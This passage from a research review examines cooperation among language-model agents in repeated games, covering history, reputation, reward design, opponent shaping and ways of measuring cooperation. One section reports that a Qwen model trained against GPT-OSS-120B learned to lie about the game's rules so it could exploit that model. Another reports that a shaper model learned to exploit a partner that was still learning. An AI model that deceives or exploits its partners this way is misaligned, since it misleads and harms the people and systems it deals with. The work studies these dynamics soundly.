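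Extra information about other players can be of little use. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average when they had neither the other players' results nor a shared norm, 17.6 with the results alone, and 27.1 with the norm alone. They suggest that models that see one another's results may imitate whoever is doing well in the short term, which here can mean overfishing. Voting on a norm also lets the group agree on a plan, so the norm provides more than information.

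### The partner's past moves

Yao and colleagues tested how much prompted copies of Gemini Pro depend on seeing one another's moves. In one of their two market games, each player chooses a quantity q and earns q × (15 − Q), where Q is the total quantity chosen by all players. With two players, the payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 25 if both choose 5, the Nash equilibrium, and 28.1 if both choose 3.75. A player who raises its quantity to 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75 earns 31.6 and leaves the other with 21.1.

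Two copies that could see each other's quantities both started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 and then to 3.75, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. Larger groups also learned to cooperate when they could see what each player had done. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, even though the total is all that affects a player's payoff. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason about fairness between individuals. But the version that showed individual moves also revealed the number of players, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

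Giving a model less information can look like an improvement if the goal is equilibrium play. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) prompted models to choose routes repeatedly through a congested road network. The models played closer to equilibrium and changed routes less often when the prompt included only limited information about what the others had done. The same happened when the prompt gave regret, the gap between a player's payoff and the best one available, instead of the payoff itself.

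Neither finding is a good guide for cooperation, because equilibrium play in a single-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, per-round regret is always 1 after cooperating and 0 after defecting, so the history would mark every cooperative move as a mistake. Regret calculated from the sum of both players' payoffs would be 0 after cooperating and 2 after defecting, which would mark every defection as a mistake instead.

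### How much history?

The most detailed evidence on the length of the history comes from *The Memory Curse*, in which copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompts stated a 99% chance of another round and showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. Seven prompted models reasoned before each move. The table gives cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma for four of them:

| Model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
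|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 100% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 20.6% |

In one game, a single round of history was enough to make all seven models cooperate almost always. Longer histories did not reduce cooperation in five of them, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed. Longer histories reduced cooperation more often in the other three games, which included a public goods game and a trust game. Across all four games, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

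The researchers attribute the drop in cooperation to old defections, which stay in the prompt and keep provoking new ones. To test this, they gave models in the trust game an 80-round history in which 78 rounds were invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, although the history was as long as before. So at least in that game, the drop came from the history's content rather than its length. They also paired models that saw 2 rounds with models that saw 80, and the models that saw 80 cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

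The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, using supervised training with no reward. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game. They interpret this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, and the fine-tuned copies played only one another, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate regardless of the history. Training on the summed reward would also produce this unconditional cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

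A long history also makes reinforcement learning harder. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are just over a million possible ten-round histories, most of which will never appear in training. If the reward requires a total, it is safer to write the total into the prompt than to show every round. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found that Llama 2 answered questions about the players' scores much less accurately when it had to add up the points itself.

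### When a player misreads a move

So far, the history has been accurate. Game theorists speak of imperfect monitoring when players see one another's moves only with error or not at all. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, and in round 1 player A misreads B's cooperation as a defection:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | A misreads B's move as D |
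| 2 | D | C | A retaliates |
| 3 | C | D | B retaliates, while A copies B's cooperation |
| 4 | D | C | A retaliates again |

The players keep taking turns defecting, which gives each an average of 2 points in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game instead of 3. Another misread move can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If misreadings are independent and equally likely for both players, over a long enough game the players spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection. They therefore average 2 points, no matter how rare the misreadings are.

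Forgiveness breaks the cycle. If each player responds to an apparent defection by cooperating with probability f, one misread move causes an average of (1 − f)/f defections. When f is one third, the average is two, which lowers the pair's combined payoff by 4 points. But if f is too high, a player can gain by defecting against a forgiving partner. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is the best response to such a partner only if f is at most 0.63, or 0.26 in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

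Pavlov, which cooperates when both players made the same move in the last round, recovers from a mistake without any randomness. After A's mistaken defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. A player using Pavlov has to see its own last move as well as its partner's.

Prompted models vary in how forgiving they are. Fontana and colleagues matched three older models with partners that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, whereas Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated. In Yao and colleagues' market game, the researchers forced one player to break an agreement in round 6, and the other raised its quantity in response. It returned to cooperation in round 7, when the first player cut its quantity well below the agreed level. (Their prompt for the other market game had told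 the models to match cooperation and punish exploitation.)

The reciprocating models that Piche and colleagues trained resumed cooperating after their partner did. Tit-for-tat does the same, so two copies of such a model could still alternate between cooperating and defecting after one misread a move. The models also had no practice with misread moves, because the game software wrote the actual moves into their prompts. A model trained on the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma would avoid this problem because it cooperates regardless of the history.

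### How many rounds are left

Under the summed reward, the number of remaining rounds makes no difference in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, because cooperation is the best choice even in the last round. A selfish model's best choice can depend entirely on that number. Yao and colleagues told their models that the market game had ten rounds. Cooperation held until one player raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 a player chose 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5. When the prompt did not give the number of rounds, the models wavered between short-term and long-term play.

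A model can also misinterpret what it is told. In a prisoner's dilemma tournament described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was 1.33 rounds. Gemini, which had only a prompt, calculated 4 rounds and concluded that cooperation was worthwhile. An expected length of 4 rounds implies a 75% chance of another round, but the true chance was 25%. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worthwhile only if that chance is at least two-thirds, so the error was large enough to reverse the best choice.

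Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that models have information that was missing from the prompt. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that prompted models cooperated 89 to 95% of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with constant defection, the prediction for players who know the last possible round. The revised version withdraws the comparison because the prompts did not state when the game would end.

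### Who the partner is

The history is evidence about the current partner only if the partner has stayed the same. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares prompted models that keep one partner with models told that their partner will change between rounds. Only the fixed partners have memory, so any difference in play could come from the memory or from the change of partner. CoopEval, a benchmark discussed later, also examines changing partners.

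If the partner stays the same, a model may not need a description of it. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched prompted models with 240 established strategies. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, the models adjusted within a few rounds. In such cases the most recent rounds are the useful ones, because older rounds reflect a strategy the partner has abandoned.

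When partners change constantly, a model needs to know how each new partner has treated others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study this in a donation game. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, and the two players then switch roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor directly. For selfish players, Zhu and colleagues derive the following results:

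| Who learns what the donor did | Known last round | Endless game |
|---|---|---|
| Only the donor and recipient | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| Everyone | No cooperation | Possible if γ ≥ c/b |
| Everyone, through the recipient's report | No cooperation | Possible if γ ≥ c/b |

The condition comes from comparing c, which a player saves now by refusing to donate, with b, which it loses as a recipient one round later if others learn of the refusal. For the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, the same formula gives the threshold of 1/3. Gossip can therefore replace a history with the same partner. However, it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because players may ignore the reports or lie in them, and constant defection is still an equilibrium.

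Zhu and colleagues then gave eight prompted models a way to gossip. After each interaction, the recipient broadcast a message in one of five tones, from praise to condemnation, and later donors could read the messages before deciding. Gossip increased cooperation, and groups gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. The models could check messages against their own experience, which limited the effect of false reports. A good-or-bad label did not fully replace the messages. The reasoning models cooperated mainly when their reputation made it worthwhile, while the chat models often cooperated even when it wasn't.

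All these players were told to pursue their own interests. If they were instead rewarded for the summed payoff, each donation would add b − c to the total, so a donor would have reason to give without knowing anything about the recipient. Cooperation would then not require reputation, but donors would also have no reason to refuse defectors.

### Messages about private values

Models trained on the summed reward can still need information from each other. In Trust-and-Split, where the winner of a hidden rock-paper-scissors hand values the coins more, a player can't tell from its own hand whether it has won. Without messages, the players can't average more than 27.5 points each, however they divide the coins. Piche and colleagues' models, trained by reinforcement learning on the summed reward, earned 49.9 each, just below the maximum of 50. They must therefore have used the messages to find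 out who valued the coins more.

Two models trained on the summed reward have no reason to lie to each other, but a selfish partner does. A reciprocating model can respond to a lie only if it finds out about it, and its own score may not reveal the lie. If the partner falsely claims to have the winning hand and the model gives up all ten coins, the model scores 0, as it would have if the claim had been true. The game therefore shows both hands before the next round.

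## Can partners exploit a model trained to care about them?

In Trust-and-Split, greedy agents, which are trained on their own payoffs, can exploit a model trained on the sum of both players' payoffs. When Piche and colleagues paired two summed-reward agents, each averaged 49.9 points per round, almost the maximum of 50. When they paired a summed-reward agent with a greedy one, the summed-reward agent earned 17.5 points and the greedy agent 50.6. Two greedy agents earn 27.5 each, so the summed-reward agent would have earned 10 points more by being greedy too.

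These averages cover eight training runs per reward, with 256 games per run, so they don't depend on a single run. But they come from one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and Trust-and-Split is a negotiation game with messages and divisible goods, not a matrix game. For the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues used a program that always cooperates in place of a trained cooperator. The closest evidence from a matrix game comes from Tennant and colleagues, whose Gemma model kept cooperating with a randomly defecting partner after training on the summed reward.

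Against a greedy partner, the agents in Trust-and-Split scored even lower than the rules of the game require. An agent that leaves the coins to whoever values them more should still average 25 points, because when it has the winning hand it claims all ten coins and gets five. The trained agents averaged 17.5, so they must have received an average of at most 3.5 coins in those rounds. This may be because they had trained only with copies that received the same reward, so a greedy partner's messages and claims were unfamiliar.

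### Why the summed reward doesn't teach retaliation

The exploited agents were still doing what their reward favoured. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, when a model faces a defector, the two players' payoffs total 4 if the model cooperates and 2 if it defects. In Trust-and-Split, a summed-reward agent and a greedy one earned 68.1 points together, while two greedy agents earned 55. Becoming greedy would have raised the summed-reward agent's own payoff by 10 points but lowered its reward by 13.

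Retaliation can raise the two players' total payoff if it changes the partner's behaviour. Suppose one round of defection would make a defector cooperate for the rest of an endless 4, 3, 1, 0 game. The total would be 2 points lower in that round and 2 points higher in every later round, so punishing raises the summed reward if the discount factor is above one half. But a model can learn this only from partners that defect and then respond to punishment. In self-play with the summed reward, both copies learn to cooperate, so training includes few such examples. Against a partner that always defects, retaliation lowers the total at any discount factor.

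Lowering the social weight doesn't reliably prevent exploitation. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 turns the game into chicken, so partners who defect could still exploit the model, and the model would exploit partners who cooperate. Inequity aversion and the product of the payoffs protect a model better because both favour defecting against a defector. Tennant and colleagues' reward, which combines the model's own payoff with a penalty for betrayal, also favours this. However, two models trained on such a reward can get stuck in mutual defection.

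### Large models can be exploited too

A model can be exploitable even if it wasn't trained on a reward that counts other players' payoffs. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to maximize its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against OpenAI's much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the larger model's weights fixed and set its reasoning effort to low. Qwen did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their scores kept growing.

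Among other things, Qwen learned to lie about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that the larger model should ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the printed example, it reasoned only about the arithmetic and never considered that its partner might be lying. Greedy models trained in self-play had reported their hands honestly, so Qwen seems to have learned to lie because this partner believed it.

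A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, followed the same pattern, with exploitation starting after about 150 steps. The run took about 56 hours on one H100 processor and cost $300 in fees, so this kind of attack is cheap. Both targets date from 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence about newer models that reason at length. The researchers didn't train either target on the game, so the results also don't show the effect of a social weight.

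### Advantage Alignment, term by term

The main remedy that Piche and colleagues tested is Advantage Alignment, which some of them had earlier helped to develop for small networks. It belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how its partner behaves or learns. It keeps the own-payoff reward but adds a term to the update coefficient, which can be written as

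$$A_t^{\text{own}} + w_t\, A_t^{\text{partner}}, \qquad w_t = \beta\gamma \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^{\text{own}}$$

The first term is ordinary training on the player's own payoff. In the second term, w acts like a social weight. It depends on how well the player's earlier rounds went, so it can be negative, and β sets its strength.

The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose moves with higher expected returns, with the probability of each move proportional to an exponential of its expected return. A player can therefore encourage helpful moves by rewarding them. If an earlier round went well for the player, the player can raise the partner's return now to make the partner's move in that round more rewarding, or lower it to make the move less rewarding if the round went badly.

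The 4, 3, 1, 0 game shows how this leads to reciprocity. With β at 0.5, γ at 0.9, only one earlier round and the own-payoff advantages from the earlier batch of four games, the weights are:

| Previous round (player, partner) | Player's advantage | Weight on the partner | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | +1 | 0.41 | Cooperate |
| C, D | −2 | −0.81 | Defect |
| D, C | +2 | 0.81 | Cooperate |
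| D, D | −1 | −0.41 | Defect |

As with a fixed social weight, the update favours cooperation when w is above 1/3. It favours exactly the moves that tit-for-tat would make. The margin after mutual cooperation is narrow, and a β below about 0.41 would be too low for the update to favour cooperation there.

The real calculation also counts later rounds, and the researchers rescale the payoffs first. Rescaling matters more here than in ordinary training because the added term multiplies two advantages. Dividing all payoffs by 5 shrinks the ordinary term by a factor of 5 but the added term by a factor of 25, so the strength of a given β depends on the payoff scale.

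Piche and colleagues tried β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose the smallest that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. When β was too large, agents could increase the added term by making their own rounds go badly, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

The added term shrinks as play becomes uniform. If every game in a group ends in mutual cooperation, all the past advantages are close to zero, and so is w. From then on, cooperation lasts only if it benefits each player, which it does when both reciprocate. The summed reward, by contrast, gives the partner's payoff full weight throughout training.

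### How the reciprocating agents fared

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost only the first round, as tit-for-tat does.

Trust-and-Split is the only game in which the researchers matched all three kinds of trained agent. The table gives the average points per round of the agent named on the left:

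| Agent | With summed-reward partner | With greedy partner | With Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy (own payoff) | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and did fairly well with each other. We can also read the table as a game between two developers, each choosing the kind of agent that will earn them the most points. Two greedy agents are in equilibrium, and so are two Advantage Alignment agents. Two summed-reward agents earn the most, but they are not in equilibrium, because a developer who switches to a greedy agent gains 0.7 points, while the other developer loses 32.

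The average for two Advantage Alignment agents covers eight runs, two of which failed and ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

In Split No-Comm, two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 points, 86% of the maximum. Against a program that claims everything, an Advantage Alignment agent earned 82.0 and the program earned 86.5. A program that always cooperates earns 68.3 against the same opponent, which earns 141.7. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two division games, so it was no substitute for training.

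However, Advantage Alignment doesn't make a model care about its partner. In Split No-Comm, its agents earned 134 points against a fully cooperative program, which earned 102.7. In Trust-and-Split, they also earned more than the summed-reward agents they played against. The method protects the model trained with it, but an unconditionally cooperative partner may still earn less than that model.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to maximize their own payoffs against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents learned to cooperate and found no way to exploit the fixed agents. This is a stronger test than a match against a fixed defector, since the same kind of training had exposed a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B. Another learner might still find an exploit, and the researchers offer no worst-case guarantee.

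### What the method depends on

During training, the model played about half its games against stored earlier versions of itself. Removing these partners made a large difference only in Split No-Comm, where the average fell from 111.4 to 82.7, the payoff from mutual greed. The prisoner's dilemma average fell slightly, from 2.96 to 2.84, and the Trust-and-Split average barely changed. Each figure comes from only three runs, and roughly a quarter of runs fail, so one failed run can change an average a lot.

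Failures were more common in the two division games than in the prisoner's dilemma. One of the eight prisoner's dilemma runs was unstable. In each division game, two runs ended at the greedy level, and in Split No-Comm a third fell slightly below the maximum.

All the successful runs used Qwen-2.5 models. When the researchers tried Olmo3 7B, an open model from another family, on Trust-and-Split with the same prompt and settings, all three runs failed. After about 400 training steps, the model's choices became much more random and its answers stopped following the required format. They hadn't retuned the settings for Olmo3, so the method itself may not be at fault, but a designer can't assume it will work on a new model without adjustment.

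The method needs the partner's advantages during training, and self-play supplies them automatically. If two companies trained their models against each other, they would have to share their payoffs, which brings back the problem of false reports. Each company could instead train its model against copies of itself, but the model would then meet unfamiliar partners once deployed.

### Steering a partner that is still learning

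Garcia Segura and colleagues developed another form of opponent shaping, ShapeLLM, that doesn't need the partner's payoffs. One model, the shaper, plays a series of games against a partner that is still learning, and the shaper's training accounts for how the partner changes. Both models are copies of Gemma-2-2b-it.

A trial consists of five games of twenty rounds each. The partner trains on its own payoff and updates its weights after every game. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five games. Training can therefore credit a move in the first game with points earned in the fifth, after the partner has changed its strategy. The shaper's prompt contains the last round and a count of how often each outcome has occurred, which carries over between games.

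In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ordinary own-payoff learners ended up with 1 point each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 points and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at the start of training. It then cut back sharply, held at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

The partner in this experiment was selfish and could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, so rewarding a model only for its own payoff doesn't protect it from exploitation while it is still learning. The shaper did about equally well whether the partner initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In chicken, it earned 2.98 points and its partner 1.01, because it forced the partner to swerve. Giving an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within each game did not have the same effect, so the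 extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's advantage. However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and partners, while keeping the partner's settings mostly the same.

The same method can also lead to cooperation. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare, for an average of 1.30 points each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper did not need to care about its partner, because hunting the stag together was also its own best outcome.

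In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6 and changed no other payoffs. All runs with a shaper reached mutual cooperation, with average rewards of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the partner. Two ordinary learners with these same payoffs still defected.

The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. They note that this shifts the equilibrium to an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. Comparing the shaper's rewards shows why:

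| Outcome (shaper, partner) | Modified table | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| Shaper cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 4 |
| Shaper defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation is worth 6 under both rewards. But the sum also gives the shaper 4 points when its partner exploits it, and only 2 if it retaliates. The modified table makes retaliation the better response, so the shaper can withhold cooperation from a defector without lowering its own reward. (A shaper trained on the sum could still gain by steering its partner towards cooperation, since 6 is more than 4, but the note covers only the equilibrium.)

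### When concern for a partner pays

Economists have studied when concern for others benefits the person who has it. In the indirect evolutionary approach, players act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. The equivalent for language models would be developers copying whichever models earn the most points.

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, assume that players know each other's preferences and respond rationally to them. They find that whether altruism is evolutionarily stable depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are complements if a player's best response to more effort by the other is to increase their own effort, and substitutes if it is to reduce it.

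A small example shows the effect of complements. Suppose a player who chooses effort x earns x(10 + y − x) when its partner chooses y. The partner is selfish in every row:

| Player's social weight | Does the partner know it? | Efforts (player, partner) | Payoffs (player, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 1/2 | Yes | 14, 12 | 112, 144 |
| 1/2 | No, it expects 0 | 12.5, 10 | 93.75, 125 |

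A player with a social weight of one half works harder than a selfish player. If the partner knows this in advance, it works harder too, and the player earns more points than a selfish player would. If the partner doesn't know, it makes no extra effort, and the player earns 6.25 fewer points than a selfish player would. In both cases the selfish partner gains more than the player.

Known concern for a partner is a disadvantage when actions are substitutes. In Yao and colleagues' market game, when one player produces more, the other's best response is to produce less, and two selfish players earn 25 each. A player known to have a social weight of one half cuts its quantity from 5 to 3, and its selfish partner raises its own from 5 to 6 in response. The player then earns 18 and the partner 36. A player known to have a weight of minus one half would earn 27.6, because the partner would produce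 less. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes extensions of Bester and Güth's model in which this kind of spite is stable when players' actions harm each other.

The prisoner's dilemma fits neither case, since a selfish partner's best move in a single round is to defect whatever the other player does. Unconditional concern therefore gains a player nothing from such a partner, even if the partner knows about it. Concern that depends on the partner can do better. For example, a few players who cooperate only with their own kind might join a selfish population in which all players know each other's preferences. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, they would earn 1 point against selfish players, as everyone does, but 3 with each other.

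In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analyzed this reasoning in a model that allows any preferences and matches players at random. If players always observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this game means mutual cooperation. If players never observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original payoffs, which means mutual defection.

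When players have only partial information about each other's preferences, the outcome depends on the kind of information. Dekel and colleagues found that mutual defection can become unstable even if players rarely learn each other's preferences, as long as they learn them with certainty when they do. Newcomers can then cooperate when they recognise each other and defect the rest of the time, without lowering their payoffs. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that a signal carrying almost no information doesn't have this effect, however often players receive it. Equilibria in which each player would lose by changing alone, such as mutual defection, then remain stable.

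Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, whose *homo moralis* formula came up earlier, study players who can't see each other's preferences and aren't matched at random. Suppose a rare defector among cooperators meets another defector with probability σ. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, the rare defector averages 4 − 3σ points and the cooperators average 3, so defectors cannot spread if σ is above 1/3. In their theory, the stable weight κ on "what if everyone did this?" equals σ. Other economists dispute their claim that such matching favours this kind of morality over altruism.

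Self-play is the extreme case, where σ is 1, because a model always plays against a copy of itself. But training the model only on its own payoff still leads to defection, because each update treats the other copy's strategy as fixed.

A partner can't see the reward a model was trained on, but it may infer how the model behaves from earlier rounds or games. Training a partner against a fixed model is a thorough way to do this. Such training showed that a lie would deceive GPT-OSS-120B and that Advantage Alignment agents would reciprocate cooperation. Predictability therefore helps a model whose cooperation depends on its partner's, but hurts one that cooperates regardless.

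### When one designer trains every agent

Exploitation requires a partner with a different objective, so it isn't a concern for a designer who trains every agent on the summed reward and keeps outsiders away. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points each, compared with 41.6 for Advantage Alignment agents. If one company owns all the agents, it may also not care which of them earns the points.

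*Comparative statics of altruism and spite (2012)* shows that when all players are equally altruistic, making them more so can lower their total payoff in an unstable equilibrium, but never in a stable one. In the stag hunt used by Tennant and colleagues, for example, selfish players have an unstable equilibrium in which each hunts the stag half the time and averages 2 points. With a social weight of 0.2, each player in the corresponding equilibrium hunts the stag a quarter of the time and averages 1.4. Learning agents are unlikely to stay in such an equilibrium, because a small shift towards either action makes that action the better choice for both.

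The case for the summed reward weakens as more of an agent's partners are greedy. If a share q of its partners are greedy and the rest are of its own type, the averages in Trust-and-Split imply that a summed-reward agent earns 49.9 − 32.4q points and an Advantage Alignment agent earns 41.6 − 15.4q. The summed-reward agent earns more as long as fewer than about 49% of its partners are greedy, so occasional exploitation may be acceptable.

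But the share of greedy partners may depend on which agents the designer chooses. An outsider with a greedy agent earns 50.6 points per round against summed-reward agents and has no reason to switch agents. Against Advantage Alignment agents, the same outsider earns 30.0 and could earn 41.6 by switching to an agent that reciprocates.

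## How is cooperation measured, and does it carry over to new games and partners?

Over ten rounds of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 30 points against a copy of themselves. Against a constant defector, always-cooperate earns 0 and tit-for-tat earns 9. A researcher who tests agents only in self-play would see no difference between one that partners can exploit and one that protects itself. Other measures of cooperation also miss some differences, and an agent that scores well in one game may not score well in another.

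### One game, several scores

The table compares several pairs of players over ten rounds. The cooperation rate is the share of both players' moves that are cooperative.

| Pair | Cooperation rate | Payoffs | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two always-cooperate or two tit-for-tat players | 100% | 30, 30 | 60 | 30 | 900 |
| Always-cooperate with always-defect | 50% | 0, 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
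| Two players who take turns defecting | 50% | 20, 20 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| Five rounds of mutual cooperation, then five of mutual defection | 50% | 20, 20 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| Tit-for-tat with always-defect | 5% | 9, 13 | 22 | 9 | 117 |
| Two always-defect players | 0% | 10, 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

In this game, the total payoff gives no information beyond the cooperation rate, because a pair earns 2 points per round plus 2 for each cooperative move. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, however, two pairs that each cooperate half the time can earn different totals. Over ten rounds, players who take turns defecting earn 50 points in total, while players who both cooperate for five rounds and then both defect for five earn 40.

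Neither the cooperation rate nor the total payoff shows how the points are divided between the players. Permanent exploitation and taking turns both have a cooperation rate of 50% and a total of 40, but the worse-off player gets 0 under exploitation and 20 under turn-taking. Against a defector, always-cooperate also produces a higher total than tit-for-tat, 40 to 22. Ranking strategies by total payoff therefore suits a designer who values everyone's points equally, but not one who wants the agent to protect itself.

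The worse-off player's payoff and the product of the two payoffs both reveal exploitation, but they don't show when it happened or how play changed over time. A pair that takes turns and a pair that collapses into mutual defection halfway through get identical scores on every measure in the table. Only a round-by-round record shows that the first pair has a stable arrangement and the second has stopped cooperating.

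*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each player's lowest possible payoff before multiplying, so that adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the product. For example, the payoffs 5, 4, 2, 1 give the same products as 4, 3, 1, 0.

### Cooperation after each kind of round

Researchers can learn more by calculating the cooperation rate separately after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These rates distinguish tit-for-tat from always-cooperate only if a player's partner sometimes defects. If both players always cooperate, their games fit always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and Pavlov equally well.

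In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared the moves in ten-round games with four simple strategies. Several strategies often fitted the same moves, so the researchers report which strategy a game resembles without claiming that the model was using it. They keep ambiguous matches separate.

Many papers group rounds only by the partner's last move, which can completely hide a strategy. Pavlov, for example, responds to both players' last moves. Against a partner that moves at random, it cooperates 50% of the time whether the partner last cooperated or defected, so it looks the same as random play. This matters in practice because Han and colleagues found that their models' choices generally depended more on the model's own last move than on the partner's.

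This is easy to check with a language model, because an experimenter can write each of the four previous rounds into the prompt and see how the model responds, without waiting for those rounds to occur.

### Scores that depend on the partner

A cross-play table lists what each agent earns with each partner. It shows much more than self-play, but researchers usually average each row into one score, and that score depends on the mix of partners. Suppose always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat all play one another for ten rounds:

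| Agent | All partners equally common | Half the partners always cooperate, a quarter of each other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 20 | 22.5 |
| Always-defect | 21 | 25.75 |
| Tit-for-tat | 23 | 24.75 |

Tit-for-tat does best against an even mix of partners, and always-defect does best when more of the partners are cooperators it can exploit. A researcher can therefore change which strategy wins just by choosing different partners.

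A stricter test freezes the agent and trains a new partner against it, rewarding the partner for its own payoff. A partner that learns perfectly will defect in every round against always-cooperate, scoring 40 points to 0. Against tit-for-tat, it will cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, scoring 31 points to 27. The test measures how much an agent loses to a partner that maximizes its own payoff. The agent's worst possible result can be lower, since always-defect would leave tit-for-tat with only 9 points. The test can also miss a weakness if the partner trains too briefly to find it. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents passed a test of this kind.

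### The trained Gemma models in other games

Tennant and colleagues trained their Gemma models only on the prisoner's dilemma, then tested them on four other games: the stag hunt, chicken, Bach-or-Stravinsky and one they call defective coordination. In defective coordination, each player earns 1 point if both choose the action labelled as cooperation, 4 points if both choose the one labelled as defection, and nothing if they differ. The partner moved at random, and the actions had new names, with action3 standing for cooperation and action4 for defection.

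The researchers measured "moral regret", the gap between the highest moral reward possible in a game and the reward the model received. Models trained on the deontological reward, which penalises betraying a cooperator, had very little regret on that reward in all five games. In defective coordination, however, a model can follow the rule perfectly by answering action3 with action3 and still never reach the best outcome for both players.

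Regret measured by the sum of payoffs varied more. All the trained models did better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in the stag hunt, Bach-or-Stravinsky and defective coordination. The results appear only in charts, but the models trained on the sum cooperated almost always, so one can calculate roughly what they should have scored. The table gives the average total per round against a random partner:

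| Game | Highest total in any round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach-or-Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 8 | 1 | 4 |

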